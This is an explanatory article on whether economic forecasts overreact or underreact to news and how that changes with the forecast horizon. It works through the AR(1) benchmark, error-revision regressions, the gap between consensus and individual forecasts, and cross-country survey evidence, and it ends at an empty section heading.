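# Overreaction and underreaction to news in forecasts, and whether the time horizon decides which occurs

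## What does it mean for a forecast to overreact or underreact?

A forecast is a prediction of a quantity's future value, such as next year's inflation rate or a company's profits in five years. Forecasters underreact to news if they change a forecast by less than the news warrants, and overreact if they change it by more. According to *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023), researchers have reported both errors in a wide range of settings, and professional forecasts of corporate earnings, inflation and GDP growth routinely fail the usual test of whether forecasters use their information well. Several studies find underreaction in forecasts of the near future and overreaction in forecasts of the distant future. Judging whether they are right requires a standard for how much a forecast should change in response to news, and a way to detect departures from that standard in surveys, where nobody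 knows it exactly.

### Horizons, errors and the rational benchmark

The forecast horizon is the time between the date of a forecast and the outcome it predicts. An economist who predicts in 2025 what growth will be in 2030 is forecasting at a five-year horizon. If the same economist gives a new figure for 2030 a few months later, the forecast revision is the new figure minus the old one. Both figures must concern the same outcome, so someone who predicts 3% inflation for 2026 and then, a year later, 2% for 2027 has not revised a forecast.

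The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Some authors subtract the outcome from the forecast instead, which reverses every sign that follows. A consensus forecast is the average of many forecasters' predictions of one outcome, whether or not they agree.

How much a piece of news warrants depends on how long its effects last. The simplest model that captures this is the AR(1) process, in which a series keeps a fixed share of its deviation from the long-run mean from one period to the next and adds a random shock:

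next deviation = ρ × current deviation + shock

The share ρ is the persistence of the series. If ρ = 0, each value is a fresh draw, so the present value doesn't help predict future ones. Shocks have permanent effects when ρ = 1, and the series doesn't tend back to a mean. Since the shocks average zero and nobody can foresee them, the best forecast of the deviation one period ahead is ρ times the present deviation x. Two periods ahead it is ρ²x, and at horizon h it is ρʰx. This is the rational benchmark, the forecast of someone who knows the process and uses all available information correctly. Actual economies are more complicated, but researchers often use this form. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, use it for the growth of company dividends, with a rational forecast that fades with the horizon in the same way.

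Suppose that inflation has a persistence of 0.8 a year and has just risen to 2 points above its mean. The benchmark deviation is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points after one year and 0.8⁵ × 2, or about 0.66 points, after five. If a forecaster predicts a deviation of 1.2 points in one year and 1.0 point in five, the one-year forecast is 0.4 points too low and the five-year forecast is about 0.34 points too high. The forecaster has underreacted at the short horizon and overreacted at the long one to the same news.

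This can happen even if the forecaster holds no unusual beliefs. A person who answered "1 point above the mean" at every horizon would underreact for the first three years and overreact from the fourth, because the benchmark shrinks while the answer stays the same. The room to underreact also shrinks at longer horizons. Ten years out, the benchmark is only 0.21 points, so a forecaster who ignored the news would miss by no more than that, whereas overreaction has no such limit.

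This result depends on the assumed persistence of 0.8, however. If the true persistence were 0.9, the benchmark after five years would be about 1.18 points, and the forecast of 1.0 would be an underreaction at that horizon too. The five-year forecast switches from overreaction to underreaction at a persistence of roughly 0.87, and economists do not know the persistence of inflation that accurately.

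A single outcome also can't show whether a forecast overreacted or underreacted. If inflation is 3 points above its mean a year later, the forecast of 1.2 was much too low, but so was the benchmark's 1.6, and most of the gap came from shocks during the year. Overreaction and underreaction are patterns across many forecasts, so researchers look for them with averages and regressions.

### Three measures and their signs

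The most common test doesn't require a value for ρ. Researchers calculate the error and the revision for many forecasts, then regress the errors on the revisions, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts the error from the revision. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, call the slope of this line the error-revision coefficient. The slope is zero for forecasters who use their information correctly, because they know their own revisions. If positive errors regularly followed upward revisions, they could have noticed and revised upward by more. A positive slope means that outcomes tend to land beyond the revised forecast in the direction of the revision, which economists usually read as underreaction. A negative slope means that outcomes tend to miss the revised forecast in the opposite direction, which they usually read as overreaction.

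In the inflation example, suppose that before the news the forecaster expected inflation to be at its mean in every future year. The one-year revision is then 1.2 points and the average error is 0.4, which gives a coefficient of 0.33, so the forecaster should have revised by a third more. The five-year revision is 1.0 and the average error is about −0.34, which gives a coefficient of about −0.34, so the forecaster should have revised by about a third less.

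Forecast noise and reporting habits can shift the coefficient even when nobody misjudges the news. Averaging forecasts causes a separate problem. Forecasters know their own revisions but may not know everyone else's, so the argument for a slope of zero need not hold for a consensus forecast. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites the finding that individual forecasters typically overreact to news, while consensus forecasts underreact.

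The second measure, over-extremity, concerns the level of a forecast rather than its latest change. It is the tendency of unusually high forecasts to be too high and unusually low ones to be too low. In *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) regress forecast errors on both the latest revision and the previous survey's forecast of the same outcome. The slope on the earlier forecast is the over-extremity coefficient. If it is negative, forecasts stray too far from their usual level, which counts as overreaction. If it is positive, they stay too close to that level, so a high forecast is generally not high enough.

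A forecast can fail these two tests in opposite directions. For example, forecasters in April might put this year's growth 1.0 point above its usual level when the evidence supports 0.9. By October, good news justifies adding another 0.5, but they add only 0.4. They made too extreme a forecast in April and then revised it too little. The two mistakes happen to cancel, since both the forecast and the correct answer are now 1.4. Without any news, the forecast would have stayed at 1.0, which is 0.1 points too high.

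Halperin and Mazlish found this combination in consensus forecasts of the current year, pooled across countries and four variables (inflation and growth in GDP, consumption and investment). The coefficient on revisions was 0.16 and the coefficient on the earlier forecast was −0.06. They rescaled the forecasts by what is typical for each country, variable and horizon, so that a volatile country such as Venezuela would not outweigh a stable one such as Switzerland. The coefficient of 0.16 therefore means that an upward revision of one standard deviation came before an outcome about 0.16 standard deviations above the forecast. Both effects are small, but with about 8,500 observations they are statistically distinguishable from zero.

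The third measure, implied persistence, compares people's forecasts with the process itself. It is the persistence the series would need for the forecasts to be right, and researchers obtain it by regressing forecasts on the latest observation. If it is higher than the true persistence, the forecaster overreacts to the latest observation, and if it is lower, the forecaster underreacts. In the inflation example, the forecaster expects 0.6 of the current deviation to remain next year, when the true figure is 0.8, which is underreaction. The forecaster also expects half of the deviation to remain after five years, which implies a persistence of 0.87 a year and is therefore overreaction.

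Afrouzi and colleagues showed participants computer-generated AR(1) series and asked for forecasts. The next-period forecasts implied a persistence of 0.85 when the true value was 0.6, and 0.45 when it was zero. Comparing implied with true persistence is probably the cleanest of the three measures, because it needs no revisions and the true value is known. But the true value is known only because the experimenters chose it. In survey data, as they point out, the process is uncertain, nobody can observe what information forecasters had, and forecasters may care about things besides accuracy.

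The third measure can be adapted to surveys by regressing forecast errors on the latest outcome. In an AR(1) process, the slope equals the true response minus the forecaster's response, so a negative slope means that forecasts respond too strongly to the latest outcome. In *Asymmetric Attention*, Kohlhas and Walther (2018) ran this regression and the error-revision regression on the same average US forecasts of output growth one year ahead, between 1970 and 2017. The slope on the latest outcome was −0.15, which suggests overreaction. The slope on revisions was +0.77, which suggests fairly severe underreaction, since growth was on average 0.77 points above the revised forecast after an upward revision of one point.

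The two results are compatible because they concern responses to different news. The latest growth figure is one of many items that reach a forecaster in a quarter, and the revision reflects the response to all of them together. Forecasters may give too much weight to the published figure and too little to the rest. A claim that a forecast overreacts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the news, and two studies that use different measures can disagree without either being wrong.

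### Where the forecasts come from

Three collections of forecasts supply most of the evidence from outside the laboratory, and they cover different stretches of the future.

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters dates from 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) reports roughly 40 anonymous participants each quarter. They give forecasts for five quarters and for the current and following year, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) also lists ten-year averages for a few variables. The survey is well suited to studying individual forecasters because the bank publishes each person's answers under an identification number, but it is less suited to studying long horizons.

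Consensus Economics, a firm that polls forecasters at banks, consultancies and other businesses, offers nearly the reverse. Its *Long Term Economic Forecasts* cover 90 countries and reach up to ten years beyond the survey date, with records for some countries going back to 1989. Halperin and Mazlish obtained a figure for each year up to five years ahead and one average for years six to ten. They had only the consensus forecasts and the spread around them, so they could not follow individual forecasters.

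The third collection is IBES, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, which holds stock analysts' forecasts for individual companies. Bordalo and colleagues use its forecasts of earnings per share, which start in 1976, and of long-term earnings growth, which start in 1981 and each cover three to five years.

### The claim about horizons

Halperin and Mazlish state that consensus forecasts underreact at horizons of a year or less and overreact at horizons of two years or more, and that the overreaction grows with the horizon. The weaker claim here is that overreaction increases with the horizon, and the stronger is that forecasts switch from underreaction to overreaction somewhere after the first year. Evidence for one need not support the other. The experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues favours only the weaker claim, because participants overreacted even when forecasting the next value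 in the series, and overreacted more when forecasting later values.

Showing that the horizon causes the change requires more evidence, because distant forecasts differ from near ones in other ways too. Halperin and Mazlish themselves suggest that long-horizon forecasts may depend more on weak and noisy signals, in which case the quality of the evidence, rather than the distance, would explain the change. Flynn, Meinert and Sastry (2026) argue in *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence* that forecasters who update their beliefs correctly by the rules of probability, but are unsure how persistent a series is, may appear to underreact at short horizons and overreact at long ones without being biased.

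If the stronger proposition is right, a finance ministry or pension fund that uses forecasts should enlarge the latest revisions to the near-term figures and shrink those to the distant ones. Halperin and Mazlish tried a correction of this kind, estimating the biases at each date only from earlier data. It reduced the sum of squared errors by about 22% for forecasts six to ten years ahead and by 2% for the current year. Bordalo and colleagues found that when analysts expected unusually high long-term earnings growth, US stock returns over the next five years tended to be low, and that these expectations alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those returns.

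Correcting a forecast based on its horizon alone can also make it less accurate. If inflation in the worked example had a persistence of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the five-year forecast of 1.0 would already be below the benchmark of 1.18. Someone who had learned from other series to cut five-year revisions by a third would lower the forecast to about 0.67 and nearly triple the error.

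## Why do average forecasts underreact while individual forecasts overreact?

Halperin and Mazlish found their short-horizon underreaction in consensus forecasts. A consensus can respond too little to news even when every forecaster in it responds too much. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same survey, depending on whether they study averages or individuals.

### Underreaction in the consensus

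Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced the error-revision regression to jointly test the assumptions that forecasters all have the same complete information and that they use it correctly. They applied the test to surveys from the US and other countries. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) later repeated it with more data in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*. They give the original estimate for US inflation as 1.2, which means the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters should have moved more than twice as much as it did. Across 13 variables in the same survey, the average coefficient was close to 0.7, and eight coefficients were significantly positive.

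Coibion and Gorodnichenko's explanation is that each forecaster uses information correctly but receives it slowly or imperfectly. Two theories formalize this, and in both the coefficient measures how much information is missing.

In the sticky-information theory, a share λ of forecasters do not update in a given quarter, and the others learn everything there is to know. If chance decides who updates, then

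new consensus = (1 − λ) × rational forecast + λ × old consensus

The consensus therefore moves a share 1 − λ of the way to the rational forecast, so the remaining gap is λ/(1 − λ) times the revision. The rational forecast's own error is unpredictable, so λ/(1 − λ) is also the error-revision coefficient. A coefficient of 1.2 implies that λ is about 0.55, which means the typical forecaster updates once every 2.2 quarters.

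In the noisy-information theory, everyone updates every quarter, but each person sees the truth only through a private signal that contains some error. Each forecaster moves part of the way towards the signal, and G is the weight on it:

new forecast = old forecast + G × (signal − old forecast)

With many forecasters, the errors in the private signals cancel, and the average signal equals the truth. Averaging the equation over everyone gives

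consensus revision = G × (truth − old consensus)

The consensus has then closed a share G of its distance from the truth, which leaves

consensus error = (1 − G) × (truth − old consensus)

Dividing the second line by the first gives a coefficient of (1 − G)/G. For US inflation, the coefficient of 1.2 implies that G, the weight on new signals, is about 0.45.

The derivation also works for forecasts of later periods. If the series is an AR(1) process with persistence ρ, the revision and the predictable part of the error both scale with ρʰ at horizon h, so the coefficient, which is the ratio of the error to the revision, does not depend on h. Sticky information also gives a constant coefficient. In their simplest forms, each theory therefore predicts a positive coefficient that is the same at every horizon, and neither can explain a switch to overreaction.

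The regression cannot distinguish between the two theories, but the forecasts are evidence against a literal reading of sticky information. If 55% of forecasters ignored all news each quarter, about 55% should leave their inflation forecasts unchanged. Bordalo and colleagues found that only 5% did so in an average quarter.

### The same regression on individual forecasts

Both theories also predict a coefficient of zero for individuals, who know their own revisions however poor their information is.

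Bordalo and colleagues tested this prediction on 22 series covering 18 economic and financial variables. They used forecasts for three quarters ahead from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of about 40 large financial institutions whose forecasters answer under their own names. The consensus coefficient was positive in 17 series, but the individual coefficient was negative in 14, and significantly so at the 5% level in eight.

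| Series | Consensus coefficient | Individual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| State and local government consumption | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| GDP price inflation | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The consensus coefficient is higher than the individual one in all 22 series. The usual summary, that averages underreact and individuals overreact, is accurate for nine of them. In eight others both coefficients are positive, and in the remaining five both are negative.

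The individual estimates also depend on how researchers treat extreme observations and differences between forecasters. Forecasters who are persistently more optimistic than others tend to forecast too high and revise downwards, so pooling everyone can create a false impression of underreaction. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed for such differences, the number of negative coefficients rose from 14 to 16. For GDP price inflation, the pooled coefficient was 0.18, but the median forecaster's own coefficient was −0.11. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, report a pronounced negative relationship for the same price index.

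In the online appendix to *Asymmetric Attention*, Kohlhas and Walther (2021) estimated an individual coefficient of −0.19 for forecasts of US output growth. After they removed the highest and lowest 1% of errors and revisions, it was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.08. Most of the apparent overreaction therefore came from a few very large errors and revisions. These extreme observations might be real overreactions to dramatic news, but the evidence that the typical forecaster overreacts about output growth is weaker than the first estimate suggests.

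### How the same people produce both results

Suppose a quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and everyone initially forecasts 0. Each forecaster then receives a private signal equal to the truth plus noise with a variance of 1. Half of the variation in signals comes from the truth and half from noise, so the right forecast is 0.5 times the signal. But everyone trusts their signal too much and forecasts 0.7 times it.

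When a forecaster receives a signal of 3, the truth averages 1.5, but the forecaster predicts 2.1. The revision is 2.1 and the average error is −0.6, so the individual coefficient is −0.6/2.1, or about −0.29.

Now suppose the truth is 2. Some forecasters receive higher signals and some lower, but the average signal is 2, so the consensus forecast is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The consensus has moved by 1.4 and is still 0.6 too low, so its coefficient is 0.6/1.4, or about +0.43.

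The same forecasts produce both results because one signal may be wrong, while the average of many independent signals is almost exactly right. Each forecaster sees one signal and should move only part of the way toward it. They move too far, so individual forecasts overreact. They still stop short of the signal, though, so the average forecast stops short of the average signal and underreacts. No forecaster could have corrected this underreaction, because none of them saw the others' signals.

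If everyone uses a weight w, the individual coefficient in this example is (0.5 − w)/w and the consensus coefficient is (1 − w)/w. The correct weight of 0.5 gives coefficients of 0 and 1. If forecasters underreact by using 0.4, both coefficients are positive, at 0.25 and 1.5. Any weight between 0.5 and 1 gives a negative individual coefficient and a positive consensus coefficient.

A positive consensus coefficient is therefore not evidence that any individual forecaster underreacts. In the example, it appears whether people underreact, respond correctly, or respond 40% too strongly. A large coefficient isn't evidence of underreaction either, because its size also depends on how noisy the signals are. When forecasters weight their signals correctly, the coefficient equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the truth, so a large one may only mean that each forecaster knows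 little.

Using their model, Bordalo and colleagues estimate that actual forecasters react to news about 50% more than they should, which is not far from the 40% in the example. They explain this with diagnostic expectations, a theory in which people overestimate the probability of whatever the latest news has made more likely. Laboratory evidence directly supports the role of private signals. In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) found that individual and consensus forecasts diverged only when participants received different signals.

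### When averages overreact too

Suppose instead that all the forecasters see the same published figure, with the same amount of noise as before, and again give it a weight of 0.7. Their forecasts are now identical, so the consensus coefficient equals the individual one, −0.29. Averaging only removes errors that differ between people, and here everyone makes the same error.

Between these extremes, the consensus coefficient falls as the shared part of the noise grows. With a weight of 0.7, it reaches zero when about 43% of the noise variance is shared, and is negative beyond that. The individual coefficient stays at −0.29 throughout. Bordalo and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model. They use it to explain why they found less consensus underreaction for interest rates than for most other series, because market prices are public and forecasters of interest rates therefore share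 much of their information.

Average forecasts can also overreact to one item of news while underreacting to news in general, as Kohlhas and Walther found for US output growth. Using data to the end of 2019, their 2021 appendix reports a slope of −0.10 on the latest growth rate, which indicates overreaction, and +0.78 on the forecast revision, which indicates underreaction. When they included both variables in one regression, the slopes were −0.13 and +0.84, so neither result came from leaving out the other variable.

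The evidence for this pattern is weaker outside US output. Kohlhas and Walther examined eight sets of average forecasts of output or inflation, drawn from the Livingston Survey of economists and businesses, the Michigan survey of consumers and two surveys of professionals. The slope on revisions was positive in all eight. The slope on the latest outcome was negative in seven, but at least two standard errors from zero in only three: US output growth, US consumer price inflation and euro-area output growth. In the eighth, US GDP price inflation, it was +0.08, which suggests underreaction.

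Kohlhas and Walther explain the combination without assuming that anyone makes a mistake. Suppose a rise in productivity increases output, while the responses of competing firms partly offset the gain. Forecasters have limited attention and follow productivity more closely. In a boom they notice most of the rise in productivity but little of the offset, so they expect too much growth and appear to overreact to high output. They still underreact to news as a whole because they sensibly discount imprecise information about both productivity and competitors' responses.

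### Private news and public news

If the split comes from private signals, forecasters should respond differently to news that they alone have and to news that everyone has. Surveys do not record private signals, but Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) separate the two kinds of news in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*. The questionnaire of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters shows the latest official figure for each variable beside the space for the new forecast. Subtracting the forecast of that figure that each person gave in the previous questionnaire gives the public news for that person, which varies between people because their forecasts differed.

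Adam and colleagues calculated this surprise for 14 variables and used it to divide each forecast revision into three parts: the response to the public news, a part explained by the person's previous forecast, and a residual. They checked which parts predicted forecast errors. Forecasters overreacted to the residual for the large majority of variables and horizons. They mostly underreacted to public news, and they relied too heavily on their previous forecasts for every variable and horizon.

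The residual could contain public news that the 14 official figures miss, such as a policy announcement, so Adam and colleagues tested whether it behaves like private information. They split it into the average across forecasters and each person's departure from that average. If the residuals are private signals, the average should be informative and the departures should be mostly noise. Consistent with this, replacing each person's residual with the average made forecasts substantially more accurate, while using only the departures made them less accurate. The errors also showed that forecasters generally responded too little to the average and always responded too much to the departures, as in the worked example.

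Their explanation is overconfidence, meaning that people underestimate the noise in their own information. Someone who overrates private signals also overrates a previous forecast built on them, and so gives too little weight to published figures. In their estimated models, forecasters understate the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of two to five. In the worked example, a factor of two would raise the weight on the signal from 0.5 to 0.8, and a factor of five to 0.96.

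Overconfidence of this kind can never push the weight above 1, but when all the noise is private, the consensus coefficient can be negative only if the weight exceeds 1. Bordalo and colleagues make this objection and cite federal government consumption, where the consensus coefficient was −0.43. But its standard error is 0.23, so this series alone is weak evidence against overconfidence.

Stock analysts' forecasts of company revenue show a similar difference on a much smaller scale. In *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, Taipliadis (2024) treats movements in an estimated unbiased consensus as public news and an analyst's departures from it as private news. When news justified raising a forecast by 1%, the average analyst raised it by 0.97% if the news was public and by 1.08% if it was private. The underreaction to public news came mainly from bad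 news. Analysts responded about correctly to good public news, and at longer horizons they sometimes overreacted to it.

Broer and Kohlhas found that the same inflation forecasters overreact to some public signals, including the previous consensus forecast, and underreact to others. They suggest that forecasters believe their own information is better than other people's. Because a published consensus combines what others know, such forecasters consider it unreliable and tend to ignore it. But they also expect it to move very little, so they read a lot into any movement. Whether they underreact or overreact depends on which effect is larger.

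Forecasters might also give private information more weight in the forecasts they report than in their actual beliefs. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, likewise find overreaction to individual information and underreaction to common information, but attribute both to strategic incentives. A forecaster who benefits from standing out has a reason to exaggerate what others do not know. Bordalo and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because they also find overreaction in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants are anonymous.

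### What this means for comparing horizons

Suppose one researcher has only consensus forecasts for next year and another has individual forecasts for five years ahead. If everyone in the worked example uses a weight of 0.7 at both horizons, the first researcher finds a coefficient of +0.43 and the second finds −0.29. Together the results look like a switch from underreaction to overreaction, although the forecasters treat near and distant news identically. A comparison across horizons must therefore use the same type of forecast, consensus or individual, at both.

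Within the first year, whether forecasts underreact or overreact seems to depend more on the level of aggregation than on the horizon. Adam and colleagues ran both regressions for forecasts one, two and three quarters ahead. The consensus coefficient was positive for almost all variables at each horizon, while the individual coefficients were often significantly negative. Bordalo and colleagues found that individual overreaction prevailed even in forecasts of the current quarter. In the output growth forecasts that Kohlhas and Walther studied, the consensus coefficient was 0.40 one quarter ahead and 0.78 four quarters ahead, so measured underreaction was, if anything, stronger at the longer horizon.

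Halperin and Mazlish used consensus forecasts at every horizon, so mixing averages with individual forecasts cannot explain the switch they found. But their positive coefficient for the near term doesn't show that individual forecasters underreact to near-term news, because the amount of information forecasters share might change with the horizon. For example, forecasters may each have their own method of estimating this year's growth from monthly data but all rely on the same few published studies for growth in five years. The consensus coefficient could then fall from positive to negative even if everyone used a weight of 0.7 at both horizons. Individual forecasts at both horizons would reveal this, because the individual coefficient in the example stays at −0.29 regardless of how much of the noise forecasters share.

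## Do economic forecasts switch from underreaction to overreaction as the horizon lengthens?

The broadest evidence for a switch comes from Halperin and Mazlish, who ran the same regression on consensus forecasts of four variables in 89 countries, at every horizon from the current year to ten years ahead. Consensus Economics collected these forecasts every April and October until 2014, and has collected them quarterly since. Halperin and Mazlish compared the forecasts with the World Bank's figures for actual outcomes, and dropped outcomes from 2020 onward to keep the pandemic from affecting the results.

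### One regression at seven horizons

For each horizon they estimated

forecast error = constant + b × revision + c × previous forecast

Here b is the error-revision coefficient and c is the over-extremity coefficient, and the constant differs between countries and variables.

The regression needs both terms because revisions are partly predictable. An unusually high forecast for the current year tends to rise again at the next survey, whereas an unusually high forecast of average growth over two or more years tends to fall. If the previous forecast were left out, b would absorb some of its effect. The tendency of the longer-term forecasts to fall is also evidence of overreaction that doesn't depend on outcomes. If forecasters used private information correctly, a high consensus should keep rising, because it would not yet reflect everything they jointly know. However, temporary noise in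 the forecasts could also make them fall.

Halperin and Mazlish standardised the data for each country, variable and horizon by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They used only information up to the date of each survey, and left out forecasts with fewer than five earlier ones for comparison. Standardising removes constant optimism or pessimism. Between 1981 and 2019, for instance, forecasters usually overestimated US short-term interest rates. Rates mostly fell in those years, so this looks like underreaction to each fall, but forecasters may have had the wrong long-run average in mind.

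The results were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Years ahead | Revision coefficient | Over-extremity coefficient | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current year) | 0.16 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.02) | 8,513 |
| 1 | 0.04 (0.03) | −0.10 (0.04) | 7,776 |
| 2 | −0.06 (0.03) | −0.13 (0.03) | 7,074 |
| 3 | −0.06 (0.02) | −0.14 (0.03) | 6,400 |
| 4 | −0.08 (0.01) | −0.17 (0.03) | 5,735 |
| 5 | −0.10 (0.02) | −0.17 (0.03) | 5,067 |
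| 6–10 (average) | −0.21 (0.02) | −0.44 (0.04) | 3,221 |

They summarise these results as four facts: forecasts underreact up to one year ahead, overreact from two years ahead, are too extreme at every horizon, and show more overreaction and over-extremity as the horizon lengthens.

Forecasts clearly underreact only for the current year, which has already begun when they are made. The one-year coefficient of 0.04 is only about one standard error from zero. From two to five years ahead, the revision coefficient barely changes, and its changes are about as large as the standard errors. Most of the fall from 0.16 to −0.21 occurs at the shortest and longest horizons.

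The over-extremity coefficients are a problem for the simple noisy-information theory even at short horizons. In that theory, the consensus error is a fixed multiple of the revision, so the coefficient on the previous forecast should be zero, but it is negative at all seven horizons.

### What a coefficient of −0.21 means

Halperin and Mazlish interpret all their coefficients in standard deviations. When forecasters raise a six-to-ten-year forecast by one standard deviation of their revisions, the outcome falls short of the forecast by an average of 0.21 standard deviations of their errors.

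The coefficient of −0.21 is standardised, so it doesn't mean that forecasters should have revised by 21% less. Suppose that revisions to long-run growth forecasts are typically 0.1 points and errors are typically 0.5 points. A typical upward revision is then followed by a shortfall of about 0.105 points (0.21 × 0.5), and forecasters would have done slightly better not to revise at all. If revisions were also typically 0.5 points, the same coefficient would mean that they should have revised by about a fifth less.

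Overreaction to the latest news accounts for only about 4% of the variation in long-run errors (the standardised slope of −0.21, squared). Over-extremity, with a coefficient of −0.44, would account for about 19% if the two variables were unrelated. The level of an old long-run forecast is therefore a considerably better guide to its error than the latest revision.

Averaging may also explain part of the jump after year five. Each forecast up to five years ahead is for a single year, but the last one is for the average of five years. Good and bad surprises partly cancel in an average, so the typical error is smaller and the same overreaction looks larger relative to that error. If errors in different years were independent, averaging five years would divide the typical error by about 2.2. An unchanged bias would then move the revision coefficient from −0.10 to about −0.22, almost exactly the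 observed change. But errors in neighbouring years are probably related. With a correlation of 0.3 between years, the coefficient would reach only about −0.15, so some of the increase would be real.

The order in which researchers standardise matters too. A rational forecast of a distant year varies much less than the outcome, because most of what will happen is unknowable. If researchers rescaled forecasts and outcomes to the same spread before subtracting them, even rational forecasts would look too extreme. A rational forecast with a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome would get a coefficient of −0.5, and the distortion would grow with the horizon. Calculating the errors first and then scaling them avoids this problem. Halperin and Mazlish's interpretation of their coefficients implies that they did this, but they describe the procedure only briefly.

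### Variables, periods and types of economy

The pattern appears in all four variables when Halperin and Mazlish estimate them separately. The revision coefficient is positive at short horizons for each variable, although not significantly so for consumption. From two years on it is always negative, and significantly so except for GDP growth at two and three years and inflation at two years. The coefficients do not always fall from one horizon to the next, but both are most negative at six to ten years for every variable.

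They also split the sample into an earlier and a later half and found the same pattern in each, though the decline was slightly less regular in the earlier half. The pattern also appeared in 23 advanced economies and in 63 emerging markets, but in both groups the increase in over-extremity is visible only when the six-to-ten-year forecasts are included, so it depends on the one horizon that is a five-year average. Limiting the data after 2014 to two surveys per year, to match the earlier frequency, made little difference.

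These checks make it unlikely that the result is limited to inflation or to rich countries. They are less informative about whether it would hold in other periods, because the data for all the countries cover the same period.

### How much independent evidence there is

The data are less informative than the number of countries and observations suggests. Of the 89 countries, 36 have at most 22 forecasts of GDP growth each, compared with 86 for the United States. At four surveys a year, 22 forecasts cover less than six years, so these countries probably contribute little or nothing to the long-horizon estimates.

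Long-horizon outcomes also overlap. The six-to-ten-year forecasts from April and October 2000 both concern 2006 to 2010, and the forecasts made a year later share four of those five years. The first surveys date from 1989, so the earliest outcome is the average for 1995 to 1999, and the years from 1995 to 2019 contain only five non-overlapping five-year periods. Halperin and Mazlish used standard errors that allow for related errors across countries and over time, but these are less reliable when the record is as short as five periods.

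The 2008 financial crisis falls in the middle of this record. Forecasters who had become more optimistic in the years before it were badly wrong in many countries at once, which would look like overreaction in each country. A single unforeseeable surprise might therefore produce much of the result.

Halperin and Mazlish tested this by removing every forecast made before 2008 for 2008 or later. All four facts still held, but the six-to-ten-year sample fell from 3,223 observations to 793. The remaining long-horizon forecasts date from 1997 or earlier, or from 2008 or later. The result suggests that the crisis alone doesn't explain the findings, but the evidence comes from even fewer separate periods.

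In another check, they compared countries only with others surveyed on the same date, which removes any surprise that affected all countries equally. The revision coefficients were broadly unchanged. This is probably the better answer to the objection because it keeps the whole sample. However, it can't completely remove the effect of the crisis if the countries with the largest upward revisions also had the deepest recessions.

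A related result in the same paper depends largely on the crisis. Upward revisions to short-term growth forecasts came before weaker GDP growth two years later, with a standardised coefficient of −0.32. When Halperin and Mazlish left out revisions from 2005 to 2007, the coefficient shrank to −0.08 and was no longer significant, whereas the horizon pattern survived a similar test.

Averaging usually makes forecasts look less responsive to news, so the lack of individual forecasts weakens the near-term result more than the long-term one. A negative consensus coefficient at six to ten years is harder to explain without individual overreaction, unless noise in the reported forecasts produces it. Halperin and Mazlish argue against the noise explanation on the grounds that disagreement between forecasters does not grow with the horizon. Testing whether individuals overreact less in the near term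 still requires individual forecasts at both horizons.

### Individual forecasts of US inflation

Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025) made this comparison for US consumer price inflation in *Long-Run Inflation Expectations*. They followed 51 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had each given at least 32 long-run forecasts between 1991 and 2023. For the early years, they used forecasts of average inflation over the next ten years. For the later years, they used forecasts for the five-year period starting five years ahead.

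Fisher and colleagues found an individual error-revision coefficient of −0.48 for long-run inflation forecasts, with a standard error of 0.03. Errors and revisions are measured in percentage points, so a forecaster who raised a long-run forecast by one point should on average have raised it by about half a point. The coefficient was the same whether they measured the outcome by an estimate of trend inflation or, for surveys up to 2013, by actual inflation over the following years.

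For forecasts three quarters ahead, the coefficient was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.18, which is compatible with anything from moderate overreaction to substantial underreaction. The gap between the two horizons is large enough to support the weaker claim that overreaction in individual forecasts increases with the horizon. It does not support the stronger claim that forecasts switch from underreaction to overreaction, because the near-term coefficient is not distinguishable from zero.

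Even the long-run figure may exaggerate the bias. When Fisher and colleagues simulated forecasters who interpret noisy signals correctly, the coefficient was −0.39. In theory, the coefficient for such forecasters should be zero in a long enough record. But each simulation lasted only 128 quarters, the noise in the public signal hardly faded, and the researchers kept only the simulations in which forecasts were too high on average, as in the actual survey. Some combination of these probably pushed the coefficient below zero. If −0.39 is the right benchmark, most of the apparent overreaction is not a mistake.

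They nevertheless reject the rational version of their model, partly because it cannot explain why forecast errors persist for years. In the version that fits best, nearly all the forecasters overestimate how precise their private information is. Simulations of that version give a coefficient of −0.47.

The average long-run forecast still moved slowly. It lagged behind the fall in trend inflation in the 1990s, and after the 2008 recession it changed little while trend inflation fell to 1.7% in 2015 and then rose to nearly 3%. US long-run inflation forecasts may therefore combine individual overreaction with a sluggish average, as other researchers found at short horizons. This is hard to reconcile with the consensus overreaction that Halperin and Mazlish found for long-run inflation across countries, although the United States may be an exception.

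Forecasters may also use different methods for short and long horizons. Fisher and colleagues cite a special survey from 2009 in which participants reported doing so. If forecasters use statistical models for next year and judgment for the next decade, the switch in method could change the bias.

### Confidence changes with the horizon too

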